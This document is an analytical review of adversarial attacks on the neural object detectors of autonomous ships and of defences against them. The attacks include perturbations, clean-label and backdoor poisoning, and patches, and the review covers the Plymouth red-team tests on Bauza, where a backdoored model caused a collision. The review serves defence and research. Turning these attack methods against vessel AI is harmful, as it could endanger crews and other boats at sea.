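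The researchers trained 42 detectors on the seven possible combinations of three datasets. They merged all the classes into one, "maritime object", and used each detector to attack all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks, 42 of them white-box. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent.

They measured the damage with mAP50, a common score for detectors. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least half of the area that the two cover together. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision. With several classes, mAP is the mean over all of them. The researchers reported the relative loss:

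$$\text{reduction}=\frac{\text{mAP50}_{\text{clean}}-\text{mAP50}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{mAP50}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Reductions are relative, so a detector that falls from 0.80 to 0.72 has a reduction of 0.10. The average reduction across all targets ranged from 0.086 with the small YOLOv3 as the substitute to 0.109 with YOLOv8. These averages include the white-box attacks and many pairs of detectors that shared training images. In 432 of the 1,764 attacks, the substitute and the target shared no training data, which is a more realistic test for an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's data. In those attacks, substitutes trained on a single dataset caused an average reduction of only 0.022 to 0.074, and neither the choice of YOLO version nor a larger training set made a significant difference.

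The lowest figure, 0.022, comes from substitutes trained on ABOships-PLUS. Manasut and colleagues conclude that the other two datasets produce more effective substitutes, but the low figure may reflect the images under attack more than the quality of the substitutes. Each attack altered the target's own validation images, so when substitute and target shared no data, the ABOships-PLUS substitutes never attacked ABOships-PLUS images. Detectors tested on those images had the largest losses in the study, probably because many of the boats are small and blend into the background.

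An attack can add many false contacts while barely reducing mAP50. Suppose a detector finds all ten ships in a set of images with confidence above 0.8, and an attack adds five false ships at 0.6. The average precision stays at 1.0, because every real ship ranks above every false one, but at a threshold of 0.5 a third of the contacts that reach the tracker are false. Judging the danger to a ferry requires the number of false ships per image above the threshold that the ferry uses.

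The attack requires no knowledge of the vessel's detection model, but the attacker must alter the images between the camera and the detector. Manasut and colleagues note that this takes considerable computing power and fast processing to do live. An intruder with such access might also be able to delete a boat from the list of detections, which is simpler, so the perturbation makes most sense for someone who can reach the camera's data link but not the computer behind it.

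Other attacks move a detector's bounding boxes instead of adding or removing them. In an NTNU master's thesis, *A Survey on Attacks and Defenses Targeting Region Proposals in Object Detectors*, Larsen (2022) reviewed attacks on the part of a detector that positions boxes and found that researchers had mitigated only three of 16. The survey covers detectors in general, but a shifted box could cause errors on a ferry that estimates distance from the box's lower edge.

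### Poisoned images with correct labels

A crude poisoning attack might add pictures of boats with the label "ferry" to a training set, and a careful developer could find them by checking the labels. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. The attacker changes a picture so slightly that people still see a ferry, while the network's inner layers respond almost as they would to a boat. A common form of the method looks for a picture *p* that satisfies

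$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|g(x)-g(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here *b* is a picture of a ferry, *t* is a picture of the boat the attacker wants to disguise, and *g* gives the features that the network computes from an image. The first term moves the altered picture's features towards those of the boat. The second keeps the altered picture looking like *b*, and β sets the balance between the two terms. During training, the network learns to associate these features with a ferry. If the real boat later produces similar features, the network may label it a ferry.

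Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, imagined pirates using clean-label poisoning. The pirates film an approach, prepare poisoned images and publish them in a trustworthy-looking dataset. A developer trains a collision-avoidance system on the dataset. When the pirates later approach a ship in a similar place, the system misclassifies their boat as a ferry. The attack requires no access to the ship's computers, but the pirates need a good approximation of the features the developer's network will compute, and the developer has to choose the poisoned dataset.

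The researchers tested the attack on two videos. The poisoned detector misclassified the boat in all 168 frames of one video. In the other, it misclassified none of the 528 frames, though it missed the object in two of them. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so the 168 errors are closer to one success than to 168. The difference between the videos also suggests that the attack depends on the particular boat and scene. That would suit the hypothetical pirates, who choose both, but it gives no reason to expect errors with boats in general.

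Confusing a motorboat with a ferry would probably have limited consequences for navigation, because the detector still reports an object and both are normally power-driven vessels with the same duties under COLREG. The pirates benefit only if the ship relies on the class to recognise a threat. The study's ordinary test results are more worrying for small craft. The detector's recall for kayaks was 0.467, so it missed more than half of them in a test that was not aimed at kayaks.

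Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, poisoned a YOLOv5 detector trained on the Singapore images. Their method finds the parts of an image that most influence the network's classification, groups similar regions and concentrates the changes in them. Like Lee and Lee's pirates, the attacker has to get poisoned images into the training set. They report that accuracy for rafts fell from 0.886 to 0.643, while the results for boats, kayaks and ferries changed by at most two percentage points.

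Ingle and colleagues' evidence is weak. "Raft" is not among the seven classes they list for their dataset, although rafts could come under "others". They report that the detector mistook 36.1 per cent of rafts for boats, but an accuracy of 0.643 leaves only 35.7 per cent for all errors. Elsewhere they say the attack was meant to make the detector mistake boats for ferries. When they compared attacks at increasing strength, a simple one-step perturbation cut accuracy to 0.132 at the highest setting, while their own method left it at 0.614. They describe the decline in accuracy under their method as more stable, but at that strength their method was the weaker attack.

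### From stored images to the sea

To work, a pattern on a hull must first be visible to the camera at a distance. Many detectors also shrink the image before analysing it. Manasut and colleagues, for example, resized theirs to 640 pixels. The table shows the width in pixels of a two-metre-wide pattern and one of its 20-centimetre stripes, on a boat side-on to a camera that spreads 60 degrees over 2,000 pixels.

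| Distance | Pattern at 2,000 pixels | Stripe at 2,000 pixels | Pattern at 640 pixels | Stripe at 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 76 | 7.6 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 100 m | 38 | 3.8 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 200 m | 19 | 1.9 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 400 m | 10 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.3 |

Stripes narrower than a pixel blend into little more than a grey patch. In the 640-pixel image this happens somewhere between 100 and 200 metres. A larger pattern works from further away, but a kayak has little room for one. Distance protects a slow harbour ferry less than a fast vessel. In its camera trial, milliAmpere 2 stopped about 20 metres from the other boat, so a pattern that works only within 50 metres could still affect its decisions.

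If the boat turns 60 degrees from side-on, the pattern appears half as wide but just as tall. Rolling tilts the pattern, the curve of the hull bends it, and spray may cover part of it. Low sun can wash out the contrast, which FFI found to be one of the patterns' weaknesses. FFI's photographs showed ships from many angles, but the researchers added the patterns digitally, so reflections and shadows on a real hull never affected them. An attacker can account for such changes when computing a pattern, but finding one that works under all of them at once is difficult. Stored images give little idea of how difficult, so trials like those on a working uncrewed vessel in 2023 are needed.

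Motion gives the ferry's camera a long series of slightly different images, but an attacker doesn't need to hide a boat in all of them. Suppose a pattern hides the boat in 90 per cent of images, independently from one to the next, and the camera takes five a second. The chance of hiding it in all 15 images over three seconds is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21 per cent. But with milliAmpere 2's thresholds (a factor of 20 in the odds for each further detection and *P* = 0.9 for the camera), the tracker needs about three detections in close succession to confirm the boat. That would happen within the three seconds only once or twice in a hundred encounters, so the boat would almost never reach the planner, even though the detector would sometimes find it.

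An adversarial pattern will probably work for several seconds at one angle and then fail for several seconds at another, and the run of failures gives the tracker a better chance to confirm the boat. Testers should report how long the successes and failures last, because a harmless attack and a dangerous one can have the same average success rate per image.

The same tracker makes false contacts harder to create. If the false ships in Manasut and colleagues' attack landed in a different place in each image, the tracker would delete most of them after one miss. A box whose lower edge lies above the horizon would get no position on the water. An attacker could try to keep a false ship in the same place across images, but this is harder than adding false ships anywhere in a single image, and the study did not attempt it.

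Poisoning avoids the problems of printing and painting because the altered pictures affect the detector during training. The attack still depends on the real boat at sea resembling the picture the attacker used. A different camera height or different weather could change the features enough for the detector to label the boat correctly.

### Defences inside the model

Developers can make the network itself harder to deceive. In adversarial training, the training program attacks each image before the network learns from it:

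$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner search is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss the attack causes. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. Manasut and colleagues describe adversarial training as one of the most common and effective defences. But it prepares the network for the kind of attack used in training, so a network trained on faint perturbations may still fail on a conspicuous patch.

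The defence can also make the network worse on ordinary images, because the network learns to ignore faint details that an attacker could change, including some that help it recognise real boats. Suppose recall falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The detector then misses 30 more boats in every thousand, even when no one is attacking. In Manasut and colleagues' tests without shared data, the attacks reduced mAP50 by only 2 to 7 per cent on average. A defence that reduced performance by a similar amount would be hard to justify by that average alone, but it could still be worthwhile if it prevented an attacker from hiding one particular boat at a chosen moment.

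JPEG compression, applied before the image reaches the detector, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of a faint perturbation. It takes little computation and works with any detector. However, a kayak two kilometres away covers only four or five pixels, so strong compression may remove the boat along with the perturbation. Large patches would probably survive. FFI's experiments with degraded pictures also suggest that an attacker could respond by including the compression when computing the pattern. A fair test has to let the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it.

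A separate program can also check for signs of an attack. One method compares the detector's output before and after the image is compressed, because compression should weaken a faint perturbation but leave a real boat detectable. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal images, which does poorly on unusual ones. Manasut and colleagues cite a second 2025 paper by Ingle, Patil and Pawale that combines an autoencoder with reinforcement learning for autonomous ships, and they consider this kind of approach effective.

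False alarms are the main drawback of attack detection. milliAmpere 2's eight cameras produce 40 images a second, or 144,000 an hour. If a program wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean images, it raises 1,440 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm reduces the number, but glare or spray can affect many successive images. The ferry also needs a safe response to real alarms. If it stops, an attacker will find it harder to hide a boat but can still halt the service.

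In the studies described here, tests on ship detectors give little support to any of these defences. Manasut and colleagues reviewed adversarial training and compression but tested neither against their own 1,764 attacks, so their results do not show how much a defence would have restored or reduced accuracy. In 2025 Walter and colleagues compared both methods with a defence that uses several sensors.

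Clean-label poisoning needs different precautions, because checking labels by eye will not reveal it. Developers can control where their images come from and keep records of every addition. They can also pass the training images through a network trained on trusted data and look for images whose features resemble those of another class, such as a ferry image whose closest matches are all small boats. Some of these will be legitimate pictures of unusual ferries, and deleting them all will make the detector worse at recognising such ferries.

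## Attacks on the AI of a working uncrewed vessel, 2023

In 2023 researchers at the University of Plymouth attacked the navigation software of Bauza, an uncrewed surface vessel that the university operates with the Royal Navy. In the most serious test, a boat running a poisoned copy of the software hit another vessel that was displaying a coloured pattern. The researchers tried some of their other attacks only on camera images, and assessed the risk of the rest without testing them.

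The group published its first set of adversarial test cases in April 2023. It reported that several attacks worked on real vessels, with consequences of varying severity, but that they behaved differently at sea than in the laboratory. In December, Walter and colleagues published RED-AI, a framework for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would), using Bauza as the test case. Both studies were part of a project that ran from December 2022 to December 2024. According to the University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS*, the project had three staff and support from the Alan Turing Institute's defence and security programme, under an agreement with the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

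### Bauza and Yellow Tin

Bauza is a C-Enduro, an uncrewed boat designed to stay at sea for up to 30 days. The Royal Navy acquired it to collect survey data, according to Scott's *C-Enduro USV delivered for military data gathering trials*. The University of Plymouth's *Uncrewed Surface Vessel (USV) Bauza*, a call for bids to repair it, gives its length as 4.75 metres, its weight as about 1.4 tonnes and its cruising speed as 3 knots. By then the navy had lent the boat to the university, where it had stood outdoors unused since 2018 and water had got into the electronics. The university wanted it back in service by March 2022 with its four daylight cameras, infrared camera and AIS, plus a new radar.

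Operators ashore control Bauza by satellite. The link can fail for long periods, leaving the boat to drift or carry on with nobody in control. To deal with this, the Plymouth team built a program called the dropout protection module. It passes images from a forward camera to YOLOv8, a neural detector trained on pictures of marine objects. While the link works, the module adds the detector's boxes and confidence scores to the operator's video. When the link fails, the module takes over the steering. Bauza then continues its mission unless the detector reports an object, in which case the boat stops and loiters until the operator is back in contact. Walter and colleagues place the vessel between the IMO's third and fourth degrees of autonomy.

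The module reacts to every class of object in the same way, so an attacker gains little by changing the class. Tam's *Securing our oceans* shows an image in which a detector labels a warship as a person after adversarial manipulation, but Bauza would have stopped for either. Suppressing a detection would keep the vessel moving, while a false contact would leave it loitering, possibly for as long as the satellite link was down. An attacker would also have some control over timing, since jamming the link would put the module in control. Walter and colleagues did not test jamming combined with an adversarial attack.

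Although the refit plans included radar and AIS, the module used only camera images. Walter and colleagues list this lack of redundancy among its weaknesses. The results therefore apply much less directly to vessels such as the Trondheim ferries, which normally steer by radar and lidar.

Yellow Tin is a much smaller uncrewed boat that carries a mock-up of Bauza's software with the same detection model. The researchers used it for attacks that would have been unsafe with a heavier vessel in a busy port, and kept manual control of the throttle during these tests. They worked in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in the university's laboratory for maritime equipment, but do not say which attacks they ran at each site.

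### How RED-AI works

To set the scope of a RED-AI evaluation, the testers and the system's owner first agree on the objectives, what is off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong and how to disclose any vulnerabilities. They also decide whether to attack the deployed system, a physical copy or a simulation.

Next, the testers gather information and build a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and where they could get in. For Bauza, they listed the software used to develop the detector, looked up its known vulnerabilities, and found several serious ones in common machine-learning tools. Updates would fix most of them, and most could not affect a model already installed on the vessel, but an intruder could use some to reach the training data.

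During the information stage, the team also found that the marine station had not listed the module in its software inventory, so a needed update might go unnoticed. The team found no policy or risk assessment for adversarial attacks, and the module had no defences against them. However, the developers had collected and labelled the training images themselves, which left outsiders fewer opportunities to tamper with them.

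Only the operator ashore received the detector's confidence scores. However, the boat would stop when the detector reported an object, so someone watching it could infer detections from its stops. Testing an attack this way is slow but requires no access to the software.

In the evaluation stage, the testers choose attacks that suit the system and the access an attacker could realistically obtain. They examine the whole life of the model, from data collection to decommissioning. They then use scenarios to rank the attacks by ease, gain to the attacker and harm caused. In one scenario, an attacker waits until an autonomous vessel reaches a port entrance or narrow channel, then displays a pattern that stops it from recognising a tanker. Walter and colleagues compare the possible disruption with that caused by the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. The comparison hardly applies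 to a boat of 1.4 tonnes, and the tests provide no evidence of how a large ship's navigation system would respond.

Finally, the testers report the vulnerabilities and suggest fixes, and the owner can ask for a retest once they are in place. RED-AI recommends further tests as new attacks appear. The published account of Bauza omits the reporting and retesting stages, so it does not show whether any fix made the vessel harder to deceive.

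Walter and colleagues call the RED-AI framework highly effective because it helped them find numerous vulnerabilities. However, they developed and revised it during the same tests, and the target was an undefended prototype. They did not compare it with another procedure, or with experienced testers working without a checklist. The tests show that teams can use the framework on a real vessel, but not that it finds more weaknesses than other methods.

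### What the attacks did

The following table separates the collision on the water from the results on images and the assessments made without an attack.

| Attack | What the researchers changed | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor poisoning | Training images and labels, then a printed pattern in front of the camera | The software ignored a vessel and the boat hit it | On the water |
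| Perturbation | Pixel values in a camera image | A boat's score fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, so the detector did not report it | Stored image |
| Perturbation of one or 50 pixels | A few pixel values | Limited success | Camera images |
| Adversarial patch | A pattern added digitally to a wheelhouse | The detector no longer reported a vessel that had scored 0.57 | Stored image |
| Model theft | Nothing | The researchers judged the risk to be minimal | Assessment only |
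| Flaws in development software | Nothing | Several known vulnerabilities, most of them fixable by updates | Document review |

### The backdoor and the collision

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that trains a model to make a particular error whenever a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. The Plymouth researchers added a trigger to pictures of vessels and changed the labels, unlike the clean-label attack that Lee and Lee studied. The trained detector still recognised ordinary vessels, but it assigned a vessel displaying the trigger to a different class. The module treated that class as though nothing were there, so the relabelling suppressed the detection.

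At sea, the researchers used printed triggers ranging from an A4 sheet to a plastic panel of two metres by one. The boat behaved normally until the trigger came into view. It then immediately misclassified the vessel, even at what the researchers call a significant distance, and ran into it. The boat was probably Yellow Tin, since Walter and colleagues give a poisoned model as an example of what was too dangerous to try on a large USV in a busy port.

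The collision shows that a corrupted detector can cause a real boat to hit another, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Walter and colleagues mention the collision only in a picture caption and do not report the boat's speed, the distance at which the detector first failed or the number of runs.

Those details matter because one correct detection might have stopped the boat. If it approached at 3 knots and analysed ten images a second, it would have covered the last 50 metres in about 32 seconds and analysed about 320 images. If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing the vessel, the chance that none did would be 0.99<sup>320</sup>, or about 4 per cent. So the trigger may have been extremely reliable, the few successful detections may have come close together, or the module may have needed several detections in a row before it stopped the boat, and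 each of these problems would need a different fix.

Distance also makes the attack harder. A detector can often recognise a vessel before it can make out a pattern covering only part of the vessel. If the module detected the vessel first, the boat would already be loitering when the trigger became clear. A trigger would be more dangerous where a vessel comes into view at short range, for example from behind a quay.

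Ordinary testing could miss the backdoor. The researchers had altered the validation and test images too, so the detector appeared to perform well. Clean test images would not have revealed the backdoor either, because it has no effect without its trigger. Training the model further on new data does not necessarily remove it. Developers therefore need to prevent tampering by restricting access to the training data and storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes when the file does. Antivirus software is not enough, since the products the researchers tried mostly failed to detect the program that altered the data.

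The team also trained a network to find poisoned images, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. In a dataset with 100 poisoned images, it would flag about 81 images, of which 71 would be poisoned. The 29 it missed might be enough to keep the backdoor working, because some attacks need to poison only a tiny share of the training data. Walter and colleagues sensibly recommend using the network to select suspicious images for inspection. They also cite a method that examines a finished model's weights for signs of a backdoor, which could help an owner who has no access to the training images.

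### Perturbations and patches on camera images

For the perturbation attack, the researchers changed pixel values in a picture of a boat until the boat's score fell below the detection threshold of 0.3. They describe a black-box method, an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes, keeps the most successful and repeats. But the caption under the altered picture gives the formula for a white-box method, so it is unclear how much the researchers needed to know about the detector to get this result.

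Attacks limited to one pixel or 50 pixels had little success. Walter and colleagues attribute this partly to Bauza's cameras, whose images have a much higher resolution than those in earlier research on one-pixel attacks. One pixel is about a thousandth of a 32-by-32-pixel image, but only about one two-millionth of a high-definition image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

As with the false-contact attacks on ship detectors, an intruder who could alter the camera data during a voyage would probably have simpler options. The search would also be slow compared with the camera, which supplies 60 images a second. In their later study of sensor fusion, Walter and colleagues found that their unprotected models took about a tenth of a second to analyse a scene. At that speed, a search needing 1,000 trials would take 100 seconds, during which the camera would take 6,000 more images. The researchers therefore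 consider this attack less likely than a backdoor or a patch. They propose good physical security, especially when the vessel is in transport or storage, and cleaning each image before analysis. Cleaning adds a small delay, and the detector has to train on images cleaned in the same way.

Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial patch exploits weaknesses already present in a model, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the training data. Walter and colleagues therefore regard patches as one of the most likely attacks on Bauza. In their published example, they digitally added a pattern to the wheelhouse of a vessel in a camera image, and the detector stopped reporting the vessel. They note that such a pattern could be printed, but give no result for a printed one. The printed panels in their sea tests were triggers for the poisoned model, so those tests don't show that a printed patch would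 fool an unaltered detector.

The conditions in the example also favoured an attacker. Rain, waves and poor light had already reduced the vessel's score to 0.57. With the same threshold of 0.3, the patch had to lower the score by 0.27, whereas the perturbation had to lower the other boat's score by 0.52. Covering the wheelhouse may also have hidden features that the detector relied on, regardless of the patch's pattern. Walter and colleagues show no control, such as the checkerboard in the Norwegian frigate tests, that could have shown whether the pattern mattered.

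They expect patches to transfer well between detectors, citing earlier work on other images, but they did not measure transfer. The results with frigates, and later with false contacts on ship detectors, suggest more caution. An attacker without Bauza's model might succeed with a substitute, but these tests don't show how often.

Walter and colleagues assessed model theft without attempting it. An attacker would need many inputs and the model's output for each, which would be hard to collect from a boat at sea. The model was also cheap to recreate and contained no sensitive data. The operator can make theft harder by hiding or rounding the model's confidence scores.

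### The case for testing at sea

Walter and colleagues argue that much laboratory research is misleading about attacks at sea. Many published attacks target classifiers that work on small, low-resolution images rather than detectors that work on large ones. Light and background also stay fairly constant in a laboratory, but at sea they change along with the target's distance and angle.

The outdoor tests partly support this argument. The sun's position was a key influence on the backdoor, and the detector recognised the trigger more consistently with the light behind the boat. Brightly coloured triggers worked from further away than marine camouflage, and large ones from further away than small ones. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing made the backdoor less effective. Even so, Walter and colleagues rank the backdoor among the most effective attacks they tried. They give no success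 rates for these conditions, and suggest a systematic study of sun, sea state, distance and material as future work.

Salt and droplets also made it harder for the software to recognise vessels in general. Suppose a detector reports a boat in 95 per cent of clear images, but in only 5 per cent when the boat displays a trigger. With salt on the housing, the figures might be 60 and 30 per cent. The trigger's effect has fallen from 90 percentage points to 30, but the vessel is not safe, because the detector misses the boat in 40 per cent of images even without an attacker. In its repair specification, the university asked for a spare forward camera with a wiper, which would improve detection but might also give the camera a clearer view of a trigger.

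Researchers could have found other differences without going to sea. The one-pixel attack was probably weak because of the size of the images and the type of model, and both can be tested indoors with realistic recordings. A diagram of the system also shows that an attacker needs access to the camera data. A trial on the water is most useful when the vessel's response matters, or when a printed pattern has to work despite glare, spray and a moving hull.

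Sea trials are expensive, and no two runs have quite the same light and waves, so it is hard to tell which condition caused a failure. Laboratory tests can isolate one condition and repeat it thousands of times. A good programme would use these tests to predict when an attack should work and then check the predictions at sea.

### How far the evidence goes

All the results come from one small group's attacks on one detector from the widely used YOLO family. The group also had inside knowledge, because Aaron Barrett, who wrote RED-AI with two others, also wrote the unpublished work that RED-AI cites for the design of the dropout protection module. His involvement would have made access and safe testing easier, but it makes the exercise a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve. The lack of defences also made success easier.

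Walter and colleagues withhold the full evaluation report and supporting data for reasons of confidentiality and security. This is understandable for a naval vessel, and publishing a working trigger or the altered model could help an attacker. But other researchers cannot check how the team selected its examples or how many attempts failed. The journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence* published the framework in September 2024, according to the team's university, but this does not remove that limitation.

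Even a modest number of runs would help. If an attack succeeds in a single run, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit for its success rate is only 5 per cent. After ten successes in ten independent runs, the limit is 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 74 per cent, and after 30 in 30 it is about 90 per cent. The team could publish such counts, with distances and weather, without revealing the pattern or how they altered the data.

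An independent replication would need a different team to run its own attack on its own boat, preferably with a detector from another family. The team would need to make passes with the pattern, with a plain panel of the same size and with no panel, in random order so that changes in the light did not favour one of them. It would also need to log the detector's output for every image to tell whether the boat failed to stop because of the attack or because of glare. To replicate the patch result, the team would also need a printed patch and an unpoisoned model.

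The sources consulted contain no independent replication of this kind. The group's 2025 fusion study again used data from Bauza. *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, a later assessment of systems on autonomous vessels and ashore, also comes from Plymouth. Ingle and colleagues worked elsewhere but tested their poisoning attack on stored images.

In August 2025, Marine Technology News' *Robosys Wins Contract For USV Integrated Maritime Autonomy Solution* (2025) reported a contract to fit Bauza with Voyager AI, a commercial navigation system. That system includes radar and collision avoidance, according to the University of Plymouth's *Marine autonomy USV Bauza*. Attacking the refitted vessel would test different software, so repeating the 2023 experiment exactly would require the old detection model and a boat to run it on.

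## Using disagreement between sensors as a defence, 2024 to 2026

An attack that deceives a vessel's camera usually leaves its radar untouched, so the two sensors disagree about what is on the water. In a 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Walter and colleagues used such disagreements to defend the kind of system they had attacked on Bauza. Their method lowers the confidence in any contact that the vessel's other sensors do not support. It worked very well against a single false contact but much less well against several. They did not test it against an attack that hides a real boat.

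### Three detectors and three checks

Walter and colleagues designed their method, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), for an operator who controls a vessel from shore. All the data came from Bauza. On several days between 2022 and 2024, the researchers recorded its 4K camera and the screens that showed its radar picture, chart and AIS contacts. The software combines these views into one image, which three neural detectors analyse. One finds boats in the camera view, another finds radar echoes and the third finds AIS symbols. All three are small versions of YOLOv8, and each returns bounding boxes, classes and confidence scores.

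Reading AIS from a screen is an odd choice, because AIS messages arrive as digital text that already contains the ship's position and size. Using a neural detector to read the screen also means that an attacker who can alter the screen image can create a false AIS contact without transmitting anything. This attack would not work against software that reads the messages directly.

To compare contacts, the software has to work out where a radar echo should appear in the camera image. It uses a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix *H* that maps points on one flat plane to points on another:

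$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\w\end{pmatrix}=H\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (x',y')=\left(\frac{u}{w},\frac{v}{w}\right)$$

Here (*x*, *y*) is the contact's position on the radar display and (*x*′, *y*′) is the matching pixel in the camera image. Dividing by *w* accounts for perspective, which makes equal distances on the water look smaller further away. Like the distance estimates on the Trondheim ferries, the mapping assumes a flat sea and is sensitive to the tilt of the hull, so the projected position is often slightly wrong. Walter and colleagues therefore put a two-dimensional normal distribution around each contact and lower the score only when the positions are unusually far apart. A wider distribution tolerates more error from waves, but it lets an attacker's false contact match a real one when their positions are further apart.

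Each contact goes through three checks. The first looks for a matching contact from another sensor when there should be one. The second compares the positions of the matched contacts. The third compares the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. Suppose an attacker broadcasts AIS messages for an oil tanker and places a buoy at the reported position. The AIS contact then has a radar echo in the right place, but the echo is too small for a tanker.

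For the size check, the researchers trained a support vector machine to classify matched contacts as plausible or anomalous. This type of program finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. It multiplies each feature, such as AIS length or echo size, by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the match by whether the total is positive or negative.

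Size is harder to judge on a small vessel's radar than this suggests. A radar beam four degrees wide smears the echo of a buoy two kilometres away across about 140 metres, so the buoy can look as wide as a ship. At 200 metres the smear is only about 14 metres, so the size check probably works best at short range. Walter and colleagues give no separate results for the three checks, so the size check's contribution is unclear.

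### How the score changes

A contact starts with the confidence score from its detector, *C*<sub>0</sub>. Each check then adds a fixed amount δ if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails. In the paper's algorithm, the software limits the score to between 0 and 1 after every check:

$$C_k=\min\big(\max(C_{k-1}+\delta_k s_k,\;0),\;1\big)$$

The value of *s* is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The paper then gives a closing formula that adds up all three adjustments first and limits the score only once:

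$$C_{\text{final}}=\min\Big(\max\Big(C_0+\sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k,\;0\Big),\;1\Big)$$

Walter and colleagues present the second formula as a summary of the first, but the two can give different results. The table shows this for a contact that starts at 0.75, using the paper's example step of 0.3.

| Results of the three checks | Score after each check (algorithm) | Final score (closing formula) |
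|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass, fail | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pass, fail, pass | 1.00, 0.70, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fail, pass, pass | 0.45, 0.75, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fail, fail, pass | 0.45, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fail, fail, fail | 0.45, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.00 |

The false tanker, in the first row, ends with full confidence under the closing formula, even though it has just failed the size check. Under the algorithm, it ends at 0.70, still far above the detection threshold of 0.3. Developers can choose a larger penalty for a wrong size, and the paper says that some kinds of behaviour deserve larger penalties than others. But the algorithm's result also depends on the order of the checks. Two passes and a fail give 0.70 if the fail comes last and 1.00 otherwise.

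The checks also overlap. A contact with no match in any other sensor has no second position or size to compare, so it may fail all three checks for the same reason. If the software counts all three failures, one missing radar echo takes 0.9 off the score, enough to reduce almost any contact to zero. The score is therefore a rough measure of agreement between sensors and, unlike the existence probability in the Trondheim ferries' tracker, does not estimate how likely the object is to exist.

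DFCR displays the score but does not block any contact. The software turns the boxes around matched contacts green, and the operator decides what to do about the others. Walter and colleagues suggest that a navigation program could later use the score, which would make errors in it much more serious.

### Results against false contacts

The researchers measured the results as mean squared error, where lower is better. The error is the difference between the software's score for a contact and the correct score, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. If the software gives a false ship a score of 0.7, the squared error is 0.49.

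| Test | Without a defence | With DFCR | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | Not tested |
| Perturbation creating false AIS and radar contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | JPEG compression 0.20, added noise 0.50 |
| Patch creating false camera contacts | 0.25 | 0.00 | Adversarial training 0.20 |
| One spoofed contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | Not tested |
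| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | Not tested |

The test without an attack used 300 scenes in which all the contacts were real. DFCR raised their scores on average, because many of them had a match in another sensor, but it evidently lowered some. The errors with DFCR had a range of 0.77, so at least one real contact must have ended with a score of 0.23 or less. The detectors discard anything below 0.3, and a navigation program that applied the same threshold to the DFCR score would have dropped at least one real contact.

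The perturbation attack used an evolutionary algorithm to alter the image and raise the scores of false AIS and radar contacts. It could change pixel values by up to 50 on a scale of 255, about six times the limit in Manasut and colleagues' tests, and it tried as many as 25,000 versions of each scene. JPEG compression was the better defence, reducing the error by 61 per cent compared with 35 per cent for DFCR. With DFCR, false contacts still had an average score of 0.54. The attack targeted the AIS and radar views together, so two false contacts in the same place could probably confirm each other.

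In defence of DFCR, Walter and colleagues say that compression gave less consistent results and can erase small, distant boats. Both objections are reasonable, but the team did not measure how many real boats compression removed. They also suggest combining DFCR with existing defences. That would be an obvious next test for this attack, since compression weakens the perturbation itself and DFCR works on whatever contacts are left.

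The patch attack targeted only the camera, and the researchers computed the patches with full access to the model. DFCR gave every false contact a score of zero, which Walter and colleagues attribute mostly to the missing radar or AIS match. Adversarial training, with 197 patches added to the training images, reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.20 and made the detector slightly less accurate on real boats. The comparison favours DFCR because the adversarially trained detector had no radar or AIS data. A crude rule that ignored every camera contact without a radar echo would have done as well in this test, but it would also ignore most kayaks.

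The spoofing results are much weaker than the abstract's "up to 100% reduction" in error suggests. DFCR eliminated a single spoofed contact, but three spoofed contacts still had an average score of 0.69, compared with 0.80 without the defence. The error rose from 0.00 with one contact to 0.51 with three, possibly because some of the false AIS and radar contacts in the same scene matched each other. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method improves as the number of spoofed contacts grows because the software has more information to compare, though the method did do better with five contacts than with three.

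An attacker can broadcast AIS messages for five imaginary ships almost as easily as for one, but producing matching radar echoes is much harder. The tests mixed AIS and radar spoofing, so they do not show how DFCR would perform against many false AIS ships without radar spoofing. It would probably do better, since none of the false ships would have an echo.

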